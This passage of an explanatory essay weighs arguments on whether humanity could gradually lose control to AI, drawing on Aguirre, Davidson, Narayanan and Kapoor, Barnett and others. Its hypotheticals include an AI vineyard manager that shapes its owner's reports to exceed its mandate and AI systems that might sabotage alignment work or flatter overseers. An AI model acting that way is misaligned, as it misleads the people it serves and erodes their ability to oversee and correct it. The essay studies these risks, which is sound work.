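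Low-stakes decisions can also add up to high stakes. Suppose the shipping company's AI makes 10,000 of the $20,000 decisions each day without review. About 50 will go wrong each day, at a total cost of $1 million. If the errors all have the same cause, finding one could prevent the rest, so a review would be worth much more than $60. The company could check a random sample afterwards without delaying any cargo. With the same reviewers, 1,000 checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one error. If the checks took a week, the fault would cost $7 million in that time. If the system made a hundred times as many decisions, the same checks would take just as long, but the fault would cost $700 million.

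There may be no error to find. If the AI slightly favors one port over another when choosing routes, always for good reasons, the second port may lose so much trade that it closes, even though nobody decided to close it and a reviewer could have approved every route. To prevent this, someone would have had to track the combined effect of the routes and have the power to act on it in time.

The decisions to stop reviewing can add up in the same way. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball, who now works at OpenAI, warns that wise decisions at every step could still lead to an outcome we don't want. If competition made owners throughout the global economy give up direct control, people would lose their dominant position in it without anyone having chosen that. This is one way routine decisions could come to determine strategic ones, as the argument from inferiority requires.

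### The slow chief executive

Wiener expected trouble wherever two controllers working on very different time scales had to act together. In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compares the slower one to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of his rapidly growing company. A year at the company is about a week for him. His staff have 50 hours to work during an hour-long meeting, and 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks, while he sleeps for eight.

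The chief executive can lose control even if his staff are loyal. Summarizing the paper in *Import AI 435*, Anthropic's Jack Clark (2025) says that the company develops well-meaning ways to bypass him so that it can run without waiting for him. A manager who asks him a question and gets an answer ten minutes later by his clock has waited more than eight hours by hers. She will soon ask him only about important matters, and then she will bring him finished recommendations, which he approves because he has no time to investigate them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he keeps formal authority but loses real authority.

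Aguirre says meaningful control requires five abilities: understanding the system, changing its goals, setting limits on its behaviour, overriding its decisions, and shutting it down in an emergency. The slow executive may keep several of these. He can close the company, set limits in advance, and give it new goals every week, though a week for him is a year for his staff. The main abilities he loses are understanding what is happening and overriding particular decisions in time.

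That may be enough control for some purposes. Ribbonfarm's *CEOs Don't Steer* (2017), an essay on management, argues that a chief executive's main job is to keep the company moving in a chosen direction while other people do the local steering. A slow executive could do this quite well if the direction rarely had to change. For example, he could keep telling his staff to make affordable hearing aids. But in a rapidly growing company, the question of whether to change direction would come up more often. While he was on holiday for a week, his staff might buy a rival, enter two new markets, stop making hearing aids and write a persuasive report explaining why.

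Besides being slow, Aguirre's executive can absorb only so much information, and his company's goals may drift from his own. In an interactive version of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre removes the conflict of goals by asking the reader to imagine being a newly made AGI loyal to its creator, a potted fern. The fern may have left detailed notes, and it can answer one question a week. Even a perfectly loyal AGI would have to make many judgments by itself, so it is hard to say that the fern is in control. Good enough notes might still determine a great deal, though.

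The factor of fifty is only an illustration. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that modern computer chips can run about ten million times faster than neurons can fire. This figure doesn't measure how much faster a computer makes decisions, because a single decision may take a huge number of operations. After deciding, the computer may also have to wait for something physical, such as a delivery.

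### Using AI to keep up

The chief executive could ask for faster help. AI Impacts points out that AI will probably also increase the pace at which people can take part in events. It could also help people detect dangers and respond to them. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball gives the example of AI systems that have found critical weaknesses in some of the internet's core infrastructure, as part of an urgent effort to secure software before attackers can exploit it.

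AI won't speed up every part of a response equally. Suppose a regulator has 100 days to deal with a new danger and needs all of them. Its staff spend 90 days gathering evidence and drafting rules, and its senior officials spend ten reading, arguing and deciding. If AI did the staff's work instantly, the regulator would still need ten days. But if dangers developed fifty times faster, it would have only two. The officials could rush their part or leave that to AI as well.

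If people left the decision to AI, society might be safe, but people would no longer be in control of it. AI assistance is therefore a better answer to the claim that speed will lead to catastrophe than to the claim that people will lose control. To meet the second claim, AI assistance would have to leave people enough time to take part in the decision.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks people should remain in control and use AI to monitor AI, with aligned systems staying ahead of misaligned ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, objects that even this plan would require limiting the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to do that.

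### Deciding in advance

People can also make their decisions before events begin. Someone quoted in a Future of Life Institute article gives the example of a walking robot. People don't choose where each foot lands, but they have agreed to let the machine choose, as long as it doesn't conflict with a higher-level command. If the robot reliably goes where they want, they are in control by Chin and colleagues' proposed definition. In the same article, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says that people are "simply not quick enough to respond to ultrafast events". That is a good objection to relying on people to intervene during an event, but it doesn't apply to rules they set in advance.

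A more serious difficulty is that nobody can write a detailed rule for a situation they haven't foreseen. They can write a general rule that the machine must stop if something unexpected happens, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. In its discussion of human control over autonomous systems, the University of York counts people as still in control when they rely on automatic safeguards, though less directly than when they operate the machine themselves. Whether stopping works depends on what the machine is doing. York points out that a car can pull over, while a ship may have to keep operating for several days to reach port. A hospital has no equivalent of pulling over, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for an economy.

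Rules also go out of date sooner when the world changes faster. If the slow chief executive rewrites the company's rulebook once a month, his staff will be following rules that are up to four years old. Deciding in advance can give people control over very fast machines in a stable setting, such as a factory, but it works less well if the setting changes as fast as the machines act.

### Choosing the pace

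Another reply is that people partly choose how fast events move. Aguirre wants governments to cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. According to Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary*, these caps would keep AI from operating too quickly or becoming too powerful. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Some companies have already paused training briefly.

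Human review can also become worth its cost when everyone has to slow down at once, because much of the cost of waiting comes from rivals who don't wait. If a law made every shipping company hold its cargo for 30 minutes, customers couldn't get faster service elsewhere, and the cost of delay might fall from $10 a minute to $1. Each company could then afford a check that would have been too expensive if it had waited alone.

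Without such a law, each company has a strong reason not to be the first to slow down. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that when one AI company holds back, its rivals can release better models and attract its customers, investors and researchers. Companies may therefore keep racing even if they all agree that slowing down would be safer. Since 2025, OpenAI has said in its safety framework that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

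Choosing the pace may also become harder later. Christiano argues in his 2026 Hinton Lectures (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) that the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security and governance it would need to brake when it matters most. In an interview quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he worries that if a company built very powerful AI and then delayed its release, somebody might steal the system or the methods for building it. He also thinks present-day governance is probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. Wiener's point about the off switch applies here to a whole industry. Because people can choose the pace, they could avoid losing control in this way, but they would have to cooperate and probably start before the danger was obvious.

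### Whether events will speed up that much

All of this assumes that AI will make events much faster, which AI Impacts considers uncertain. In *Fund UberTool?*, the economist Robin Hanson gives a historical reason for doubt. Tools sometimes help to improve one another in a sudden burst of progress, but most of these bursts soon run out, and he counts no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. That is a good reason to be sceptical of predictions of a fourth, but it doesn't show that AI could not cause one. It also has little bearing on fast decisions in banks or armies, which don't depend on how fast the world economy grows.

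Physical experiments could also limit the pace. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that even a superintelligent system would have to wait for the results of its tests. Since major breakthroughs take months or years, it expects an "explosion in slow motion". Compulsory approvals would slow such a system even more, relative to its abilities. For example, a drug might need twelve months of work and three months of approvals. If AI cut the work to one month, the whole project would take four months instead of fifteen. Making the work twelve times as fast would therefore make the project less than four times as fast.

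But approvals would now take up three-quarters of the project, and the developers would have much more to gain from removing them. A slow-motion explosion could also be too fast for a legislature that takes several years to pass a law. And physical limits give much less protection in purely digital settings. The paper's own exceptions include financial transfers at machine speed and changes to cloud computing systems by any person or software with the right credentials. To slow these down, it recommends safeguards such as physical keys and rules that require several people to authorise an action.

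AI Impacts also objects that the argument from speed would justify worrying about a wide range of technologies, many of which turned out not to be so dangerous. The telegraph, for instance, cut the time for a message to cross the Atlantic from days to minutes, but a person still had to read the message and decide what to do. An AI system can read the message, decide and send the reply without waiting for a person.

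## The case that superior software does not disempower its owners

A chess program on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion, but nobody loses power by owning one. AI Impacts makes this point more generally alongside its argument from inferiority. People own plenty of software that is far better than they are at its task and may make many "decisions" while carrying out their will, but they don't generally seem to be disempowered by it. If the same is true of AI, people could still control the future even if AI made most of the world's decisions.

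### What an owner keeps

Suppose a woman owns a vineyard and buys software to run its irrigation. Over a summer, the software opens and closes valves thousands of times based on soil readings she never looks at. She still decides what the water is for, because she chose to grow grapes. If the vines wither, she will notice, and she can replace the software. She also sells the wine, so she profits when the software works well.

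A vineyard owner who uses irrigation software probably has more control over the vineyard than she had with a hose, since she can now aim for a particular harvest and usually get it. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) objects that people who worry about AI seem to treat control as zero-sum, as if people must lose whatever machines gain. Bales also separates machines' gains from people's losses. He mostly assumes that AI systems will gain a lot of power, and then asks whether people would lose theirs.

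Grace also expects owners to keep the money their AI systems earn, because the systems probably won't need wages to motivate them. A system might still gain a little influence through its work. For example, one that writes advertisements could choose wording that slightly favours its own goals while still selling the product. But without pay or property, it could not easily build up power the way a successful person does.

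### Better judgment and power

The argument from inferiority assumes that AI will be much better than people at making decisions, but Grace points out that people will have AI tools too. An AI agent making art in 2022 would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in 2022 using the latest image generators. The agent still benefits from having its abilities built in, just as someone who can multiply in her head does it more often than someone who has to find a calculator. Grace thinks this matters mainly for quick, minor tasks, since taking a minute to find a calculator is unlikely to worsen a decision about a mortgage.

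A reader replied to her essay that if AI is better than a person, then two AI systems working together will beat a person working with one. That is true if the person contributes nothing the second system lacks. The loan officer who could correct only nine AI errors per thousand decisions contributes something, but a bank may not think it worth her salary.

Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and Grace guesses that forks are already about 95% as good as they can be. She sees far more room in competitive tasks, where a small advantage over a rival can matter a lot however good both sides already are. But the pressure to delegate is also strongest in these tasks.

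People don't understand AI systems well enough to know what they will do, so an employer may prefer a slightly less capable person whose behaviour she can predict. This should slow delegation where AI is only a little better than a person, though it would not stop an employer who stood to gain enormously from delegating.

Grace also doubts that intelligence brings power by itself. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American can order drinks from across the oceans because he benefits from what millions of people have learned and built. By her very rough figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. The power of AI systems would also depend on what society allowed them to do, such as own property, which might not be much. Still, her best guess is that AI would easily surpass people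 at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, which would make it a stronger competitor than its intelligence alone suggests.

These are good reasons to doubt that a clever machine would quickly seize power. They are a weaker reply to the argument from inferiority, in which people hand their decisions to machines because the machines are more competent. Airline passengers let the pilot fly because she is better at it, whatever her IQ or salary.

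### When the software becomes a manager

Irrigation software does not plan its own work, advise its owner or supervise anyone, but AI agents can already do some of this. A coding agent, for example, can work out for itself which steps a task requires.

Suppose the vineyard owner replaces her software with an AI manager and asks it for a profitable year. It decides that this requires a loan, a new wine merchant and fewer vines, and assigns other AI systems to each task. It also writes her monthly report on how well the vineyard is doing, and persuades her that the loan was a good idea.

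She still receives the profits, but her other two protections are weaker. "A profitable year" leaves open nearly everything she used to decide, including whether to tear up her grandfather's vines. She can dismiss the manager, but it supplies most of what she knows about its performance. If its aims differed from hers, it could use this position to make decisions she never meant to give it, as AI Impacts predicts in step 3 of its argument.

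### The comparison with companies

Most people already depend on organisations that are far more capable than they are. No individual could build a modern car from scratch, but car buyers aren't ruled by car companies. A carmaker that sells faulty brakes damages its reputation, loses customers to its rivals and may have to pay damages in court. AI Impacts suggests that AI could work the same way, with people keeping track of which systems are trustworthy and making them compete for users.

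Grace tests the standard argument for AI risk by replacing "AI" with "corporation". The original argument is roughly that superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, that those goals will probably be terrible for people, and that the systems will be able to take control of the future. In her version, corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals that humanity would want, and one that pursued only revenue might do well for a time before it harmed society. Corporations are also far more capable than individuals, so they should gradually accumulate power. The conclusion is that corporations will probably ruin the future. Corporations do cause real problems, but few people think they are an existential threat.

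She considers the replies that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in to some extent, and that corporations may not be intelligent or coherent enough to destroy the world. But if these differences explain why corporations are safe, anyone making the argument about AI has to mention them and show that AI lacks the same protection.

The argument from inferiority does rely on one such difference. A shopper who lets a supermarket decide what to stock leaves the decision to other people, but if she lets an AI system decide, there may be no person making the decision.

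The people inside a company also restrain it. Engineers refuse to approve unsafe designs, accountants tell journalists about fraud, and directors worry about going to prison. How fast the staff can think also limits how fast the company can make decisions. If AI did all the work, the company could keep its name, its customers and its legal duties, but most of these restraints would disappear.

Competition and reputation would remain, but they work best when customers can recognise failure, as they can when a restaurant gives them food poisoning. A pension fund can invest badly for decades before its members find out, and bad strategic advice is similarly hard to recognise. In Cotra's story of the child who inherits a company, competition for the job of running it only brings him more applicants he can't judge.

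Companies have also sometimes overpowered people. The East India Company ruled much of India with its own army until the British state took over its territories in 1858, and Indians could not switch to a competitor that treated them better. A modern carmaker poses less of a threat partly because it operates under a much stronger state, whose courts it can't ignore.

### If people own the machines

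A company with no human staff would still have human shareholders. Tom Davidson makes this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* against Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that people would lose influence once institutions no longer needed their work. He agrees that human wages would end, but argues that if AI systems earned no wages either, all income would go to the people who own capital.

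Suppose a country of 100 people produces $10 million a year. Wages make up $6 million, or $60,000 for each person. The other $4 million goes to the ten people who own all the land, buildings and machines, so each of them receives another $400,000. If AI then takes over all the work and output stays the same, humans still receive all the income, but each owner gets $1 million and the other 90 people get nothing.

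If AI also raised output tenfold, to $100 million, a 5.4% tax would be enough to restore the other 90 people's old incomes. Davidson thinks that even if AI systems somehow earned and kept wages, people could tax those wages at more than 50%. If the systems earned $30 million of the $100 million and the state took half of that, people would still have $85 million. He also thinks competition might drive AI wages down to the cost of running the systems, because it is easy to make more of them.

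Davidson applies similar reasoning to culture. AI might produce most of what people read and watch, but people would have the money and so would decide what sold. Some would fall for addictive or manipulative material. He expects them to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy the people who are flourishing. He admits that this argument is not conclusive, and he seems optimistic about how quickly people learn from one another's mistakes.

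Davidson accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence over the state if it no longer needed their labour. But he finds it hard to see, concretely, how the people in charge, such as Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the heads of AI companies, would end up disempowered. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people control them. If they had solved alignment, they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes it easier to sustain an agreement that each might be tempted to break if they dealt only once.

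Davidson therefore expects gradual disempowerment to leave a few people with extreme power if AI systems are aligned. He guesses that the disempowerment of *all* humans despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This ratio doesn't give the probability of any of these outcomes. If the more likely ones had a 30% chance, for example, the disempowerment of everyone would have a 3% chance. Davidson describes his notes as very rough, after a couple of days spent on the paper, and he doesn't derive the ratio from anything, so it is best read as a summary of how unconvincing he found the case.

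The 90 people without property lose control of their country whether or not the ten owners stay in control. But the difference still matters to the 90, because owners who were still in control could change their minds and share their power.

Whether the ten would be in control depends partly on what ownership is. A title to land is a claim that courts and police will enforce. Russian landowners had valid titles until the revolution of 1917, when other people took their land. If AI systems did the work of the courts, the police and the army, the owners' claims would depend on those systems continuing to enforce them. Aligned AI would perhaps do so, but then alignment would be protecting the owners, and their titles would add little.

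Income is also different from control, and the owners in Davidson's argument are more secure in their wealth than in their real authority. Davidson says that he could keep up with competitors by letting his AI systems make him as much money as possible with no oversight. He would be like an heir living on a trust fund. He could spend the money as he liked, which is a kind of control, but his trustees would decide which factories to build and which technologies to develop. His say in those decisions would depend on whether he could understand what the trustees were doing and replace them.

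Davidson also makes the best case he can against his own view, and finds it more convincing than he expected. In this scenario, about 20 companies develop frontier AI, hundreds more adapt it for customers, and competition rewards people who use AI systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. To stay comfortable with this, people convince themselves that it is fine for AI to spend some resources on its own preferences, that they don't care what happens in 20 years, and that the systems that warn them are no more truthful than the ones that flatter them. Careful people keep their share for a while but become a shrinking minority, as the other owners willingly give up theirs.

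He doubts that such mild misalignment would last. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment, at more than a hundred times human speed. If they were aligned enough to make some progress, each improvement would help with the next. If they made little progress, they might be sabotaging the work, and people would face the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power. Or they might just have no motive to help, which he thinks people would probably notice and try to correct. He concedes that the mild misalignment might persist anyway. He also worries less because people could respond to gradual problems as they appeared, with a much better understanding than anyone has now. But people would lose some of their means of responding in the meantime. For example, workers can't put pressure on anyone by going on strike once AI has replaced them.

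### Resistance

Davidson relies mostly on leaders protecting their own position, while Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects many other people to fight for theirs. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, criticises the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who compares society to a frog in slowly heating water. He says that every feedback loop in both scenarios makes things worse, and that neither scenario includes corrective loops, in which harm provokes a reaction that reduces it, as a price rise can provoke a boycott.

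Jedlička has some historical reason to expect conflict. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Opposition to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data, and union action by Hollywood writers in 2023. He adds that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. He also expects countries to differ. The European Union, for instance, may cushion job losses better than the United States because it has a stronger tradition of protecting workers.

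But the Luddites did not stop the looms, and Jedlička grants that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. The writers had more leverage because studios needed their scripts. This kind of resistance is strongest before AI can do the work, which is also when its effects are hardest to see. Kulveit and colleagues consider a revolt, but they expect governments with AI-run security forces to suppress it.

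Jedlička's idea of a "social singularity" suggests how resistance could come early enough. He uses the term for the point at which people's expectations of very powerful AI change its course, whether or not the technology has arrived. Some predictions are self-fulfilling, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A prediction that AI will disempower people could instead be self-defeating, if it frightens them into preventing that outcome.

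Even so, a conflict could end in several ways. Jedlička notes that a failed uprising may strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias, since the fact that societies have often corrected themselves doesn't guarantee they will do so when faced with something cleverer than they are. He accepts that people could still lose control permanently. His argument makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less plausible, but it does little to show who would win a conflict.

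### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the most influential argument that people will stay in control of AI. The paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society over decades, as businesses turn new methods into products and customers slowly learn to use them. In the future they describe, people and organisations hold most of the control, and people spend more and more of their working time controlling AI.

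*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that control over AI lies mostly outside the AI system. On this view, AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and a long chain of events separates a new ability from its effects on society, so people can intervene at many points. Many of the limits on an AI system's power are also external, so it could not remove them by improving itself. For example, a hospital's AI might become ten times better at diagnosis overnight, but it would still have no licence to prescribe drugs.

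Some evidence suggests that AI's effects on society do not follow directly from its abilities. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast of the next five years. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions eerily accurate, but he has conceded that his predictions about society were mostly wrong in direction. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Mounk recalled someone in Silicon Valley telling him in 2017 that robots would be building skyscrapers within 18 months. Narayanan told him that people can collectively do a lot to shape how AI affects professions, the economy and democracy.

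However, an external limit lasts only as long as people keep it in place. If the hospital's AI became much better than its doctors, patients and insurers might demand that the law let the AI prescribe. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that society could then decide deliberately, and could refuse. Defenders of the argument from inferiority would expect society to agree, one hospital after another, because each refusal would seem to lead to deaths.

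*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan himself seems to envisage chief executives leaving most or all of a company's big decisions to AI. If that account is fair, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that control stays mainly with people, unless approving the AI's decisions counts as control. The executives would keep their formal authority but might have little real authority left.

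The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several other parts of the view, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling AI systems is enough to limit the risk even if they are not aligned. The disagreement about speed matters a lot because a slow spread over decades would give people time to find out which external limits work and repair the ones that don't.

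In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on preparing for harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that policymakers should invest heavily in resilience, meaning many separate defences across society. Otherwise they may have to resort to harsher and less effective measures, such as trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading at all. Whether AI remains a normal technology therefore depends on whether governments make this investment.

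The two authors also limit their claims to a world with AI much more advanced than today's, and say they don't know what comes after it. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have predicted computers. That is a reasonable way to plan, but it doesn't answer the argument from inferiority over the long run, when that argument's defenders expect it to matter most.

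### Tools, agents and whole economies

The argument that superior software does not disempower its owners is convincing when the software is a tool. People have long owned machines that outperform them, and a vineyard owner has nothing to fear from her irrigation system. But few people who expect humanity to lose control think that tools of this kind will cause it.

The objection also holds for an AI agent if its owner can dismiss it in practice. Suppose a rival AI manager would earn the vineyard $4,000 a year more than the present one, and the owner expects to keep a new manager for five years. Switching would gain her $20,000 but cost $30,000 in lost contracts, unreadable records and early mistakes, so she should keep the present manager. It can earn up to $6,000 a year less than its best rival before she has reason to replace it. If switching cost only $5,000, that margin would be $1,000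 a year.

The value of an owner's right to dismiss an agent therefore depends largely on the cost of switching. That cost could be high for businesses too. A July 2026 essay by Narayanan and Akash Kapur, listed in *At a glance*, is about the risk of companies becoming locked in to their AI suppliers. The calculation also assumes that the owner knows how much money she is losing. If she relies on the current manager to tell her, she could lose much more than $6,000 a year before she acts.

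The objection goes beyond its evidence if it is meant to cover all AI. Every case of harmless superior software comes from a world in which people still do most of the managing and can take over again if the software fails. If only one vineyard owner uses an AI manager, she can dismiss it and hire someone who has run a nearby vineyard. But if every vineyard has used AI managers for 30 years, the experienced human managers have retired and nobody has trained to replace them. The owners can still switch to other AI managers, but they can no longer go back to human ones.

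## The case that control could be lost and things still go well

Even if people lost control of the future, it would take a further argument to show that the future would be bad. Some writers think AI might look after people better than they look after themselves, or that people could live well by trading with it. Others think that the AI systems' own lives could make the future worth having, or that people never had much control to lose. These arguments can't simply be combined into a stronger one, because they use different standards for what counts as going well.

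### Good for whom

A future is *good for humans* if the people in it live well. It is *good by human values* if people would want it on reflection, and they might want it partly for things that benefit no human, such as thriving coral reefs. It is *good impartially* if it contains a lot of whatever makes lives worth living, whether for people, animals or machines.

Bales describes a divided galaxy in which humanity flourishes on Earth while AI systems build a civilisation everywhere else. This is good for humans whatever the AI systems do. It might still be a terrible waste by human values if the AI systems only built more machines. Whether it is good from an impartial point of view depends on whether the AI systems can feel anything and whether they enjoy their lives.

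Someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe can depend more on what they value than on what they expect to happen. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that he put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, but would put it at 5–10% if he thought that a future shaped by unrestrained competition was valuable. He would expect much the same events in either case.

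### Aligned AI might decide better

Davidson complains in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that Kulveit and colleagues treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. He says that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could be much better in all these respects, so refusing to hand over control to it could be "a grave mistake". He compares people who insisted on making the big decisions in a world with such AI to a ten-year-old who insisted on making them.

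Davidson expects people to end up making almost no decisions, and he thinks that would be fine as long as the decisions were good for them or were what they would have wanted. He even suggests that handing decisions to AI could increase people's effective control. That fits the definition of control as reliably achieving one's goals, since a patient who lets a surgeon choose where to cut is more likely to recover than one who chooses for himself. But the patient still chose to have the operation. If people stopped setting goals altogether, they would have lost control even if they got everything they would have asked for.

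This argument supports the claim that the future could be good for humans, and perhaps also good by human values. Even aligned AI could achieve one without the other. For example, an AI that aimed at what is good for people might stop a man from climbing a dangerous mountain, while one that aimed at what people want would let him climb it. Some people also value governing themselves, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to benevolent rule by AI for roughly that reason. The argument gives little reason to expect the future to be good from an impartial point of view, since an AI could serve people perfectly by treating animals or other machines as badly as its owners liked.

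Davidson uses the example of a ten-year-old to argue that an adult should make the decisions, but in Cotra's analogy, an eight-year-old heir can't tell which adult to trust. If both are right, people need to establish that an AI is aligned before they hand decisions over to it, because afterwards they might be unable to check or to take those decisions back. Davidson accepts much of this. He has in mind a world with "strong evidence of deep alignment", and he says being well aligned means more than not trying to kill everyone.

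An example with invented numbers shows how much the timing of a handover matters. Suppose a future in which people keep muddling through is worth 60, one run by aligned AI is worth 90, and one run permanently by misaligned AI is worth nothing. Handing over control is then better than keeping it forever only if the chance of alignment is above two-thirds. At 70%, handing over now is worth 63 on average. But if ten more years of research would raise the chance to 95%, waiting and then handing over would be worth 85.5. Waiting would be better even if those ten years carried a one-in-four risk of some other disaster that left nothing of value.

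Refusing forever to give up control to AI could be a grave mistake, as Davidson says, and so could hurrying. There would be less reason to wait if further research could show nothing more about whether the AI was aligned.

### Living by trade

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks people could do well even among AI systems that had separate goals. Replying to Kulveit and colleagues, he argues that such systems could still gain from trading with people. Even if nobody wanted human labour, people could live off the land, businesses and shares they owned, as retirees do now. He adds that if the rest of society decided to kill you or take your possessions, you already couldn't stop it. Few people fear this, because the law protects them, and Barnett thinks the law could protect humanity in the same way.

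Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* makes a similar case from the behaviour of companies. Corporations don't love anybody, but they mostly obey the law and sell people useful things. The essay predicts that machines will make more and more corporate decisions until they run the world, and that people will enjoy cheaper goods and more leisure as a result. The machines would be motivated to cater to people "at least for a while". The essay argues that superintelligent AI in the hands of governments is much more worrying, because governments make their own laws. This exception is awkward for Barnett, whose argument depends on the law staying in place after the most powerful parties no longer need people.

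Barnett is right that a smaller share doesn't have to mean a worse life. Imagine that people own 99% of the world's wealth and AI systems own 1%. People earn 5% a year on their investments, AI systems earn 10%, and everyone reinvests everything. The AI systems catch up after about 99 years. After 200 years, people own less than 1% of the total, but they are about 17,000 times as rich as at the start.

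An economy that kept growing like that would eventually run short of something. Duvenaud thinks people might live in luxury for a long time before land or energy became so scarce that they had to compete with machines for it. In the scenario he describes to Wiblin, a small group of people live happily on an acre of land and take no part in the economy. The government, or those who do take part in it, come to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same acre and energy could support millions of virtual beings that they consider more deserving.

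An owner can refuse to sell his acre, however much a data centre would pay for it. But he also has to buy food, which gets more expensive as machines bid up the price of farmland. Taxes might also force him to sell. A yearly tax of 1% on an acre worth $10,000 is $100, but if the acre came to be worth $100 million, the tax would be $1 million. Barnett's retirees would be safe only if they owned enough of whatever was scarce, or if somebody exempted them.

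It is unclear why AI systems would respect human property. One reader asked Barnett whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. Workers respect retirees' pensions partly because they expect to draw one themselves, and retirees vote in large numbers. Those protections may not carry over to humans living alongside AI systems, which would never expect to become human. Their best reason to respect human property may be that they would need property law to deal with one another and might not want to set a precedent by robbing anyone.

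Robin Hanson thinks that many competing AI systems would be more likely than a single dominant one to preserve the property rights of what he calls "obsolete humans". But he warns in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that people's hopes of living off their investments are "far from assured" if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's pace. At that rate, a retiree's property rights would have to survive 2,500 years' worth of change over a 25-year retirement.

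If the law did hold, people would live well. But trade would not make the future good by human values, because the AI systems could spend their own growing share on anything, including things that people found worthless or horrible.

### What happened to aristocrats and kings

Barnett's historical example is the aristocracy, which lost influence as economies industrialised. He argues that most people don't think of this as a tragedy because individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse than before, and most other people lived better.

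Duvenaud draws the opposite lesson. The English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet they missed out on most of an enormous new source of wealth. As far as he understands, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Kings who once had absolute power and owned everything became figureheads. Duvenaud fears that people could likewise become the "useless head of state" of a machine economy they don't understand.

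He describes himself as an amateur in these subjects and gives no figures for what the aristocrats lost. The losses surely varied from family to family. The Grosvenors owned the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia, and they grew immensely rich as London expanded onto their land. Families who depended on farm rents did much worse when cheap American grain arrived in the late nineteenth century. How a displaced group fared seems to have depended a great deal on whether it owned something that was in demand in the new economy.

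The British monarchy is a clearer example of an owner becoming a figurehead. The king can still formally refuse assent to a law, but no monarch has done so since 1708. He keeps his palaces, a public income and a great deal of deference, while elected politicians govern. The arrangement has lasted partly because it suits the politicians, who have nothing to fear from a king who never uses his powers. Other royal families fared worse. French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI in 1793, and the Bolsheviks shot Nicholas II with his wife and children in 1918.

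Britain's aristocrats had some advantages that people might share if AI overtook them. They lived under the same laws as the industrialists who overtook them, so a Parliament that seized a duke's estate would have alarmed every mill owner. Tolerating them also took few resources, since one person can consume only so much. Other advantages would be harder to keep. Dukes could marry their children to industrialists and send their younger sons into banking or the law, because aristocrats were about as capable as anyone else. If AI did every job better, people would have no new occupation to take up. Industrialists also needed clean air and edible food as much as the dukes did, and AI would not.

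This history shows that a group can lose power and go on living comfortably for centuries. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the new rulers don't need the same things to stay alive. Barnett's other reason, that most people gained from the aristocrats' decline, applies to AI only if things can be good or bad for AI systems, because otherwise no one would benefit from humanity's decline.

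### If the machines' own lives count

Barnett thinks AI systems may well be "moral patients", beings whose interests matter for their own sake. He argues that, from an impartial point of view, it makes more sense to distinguish minds by whether they can feel, and that distinguishing them by whether they are biological or silicon is arbitrary. The minds that can feel could include AI systems as well as people. Most parents are glad when their children grow up and pursue their own goals, as long as the children do so peacefully and lawfully, and Barnett would take the same attitude toward AI systems that act for themselves.

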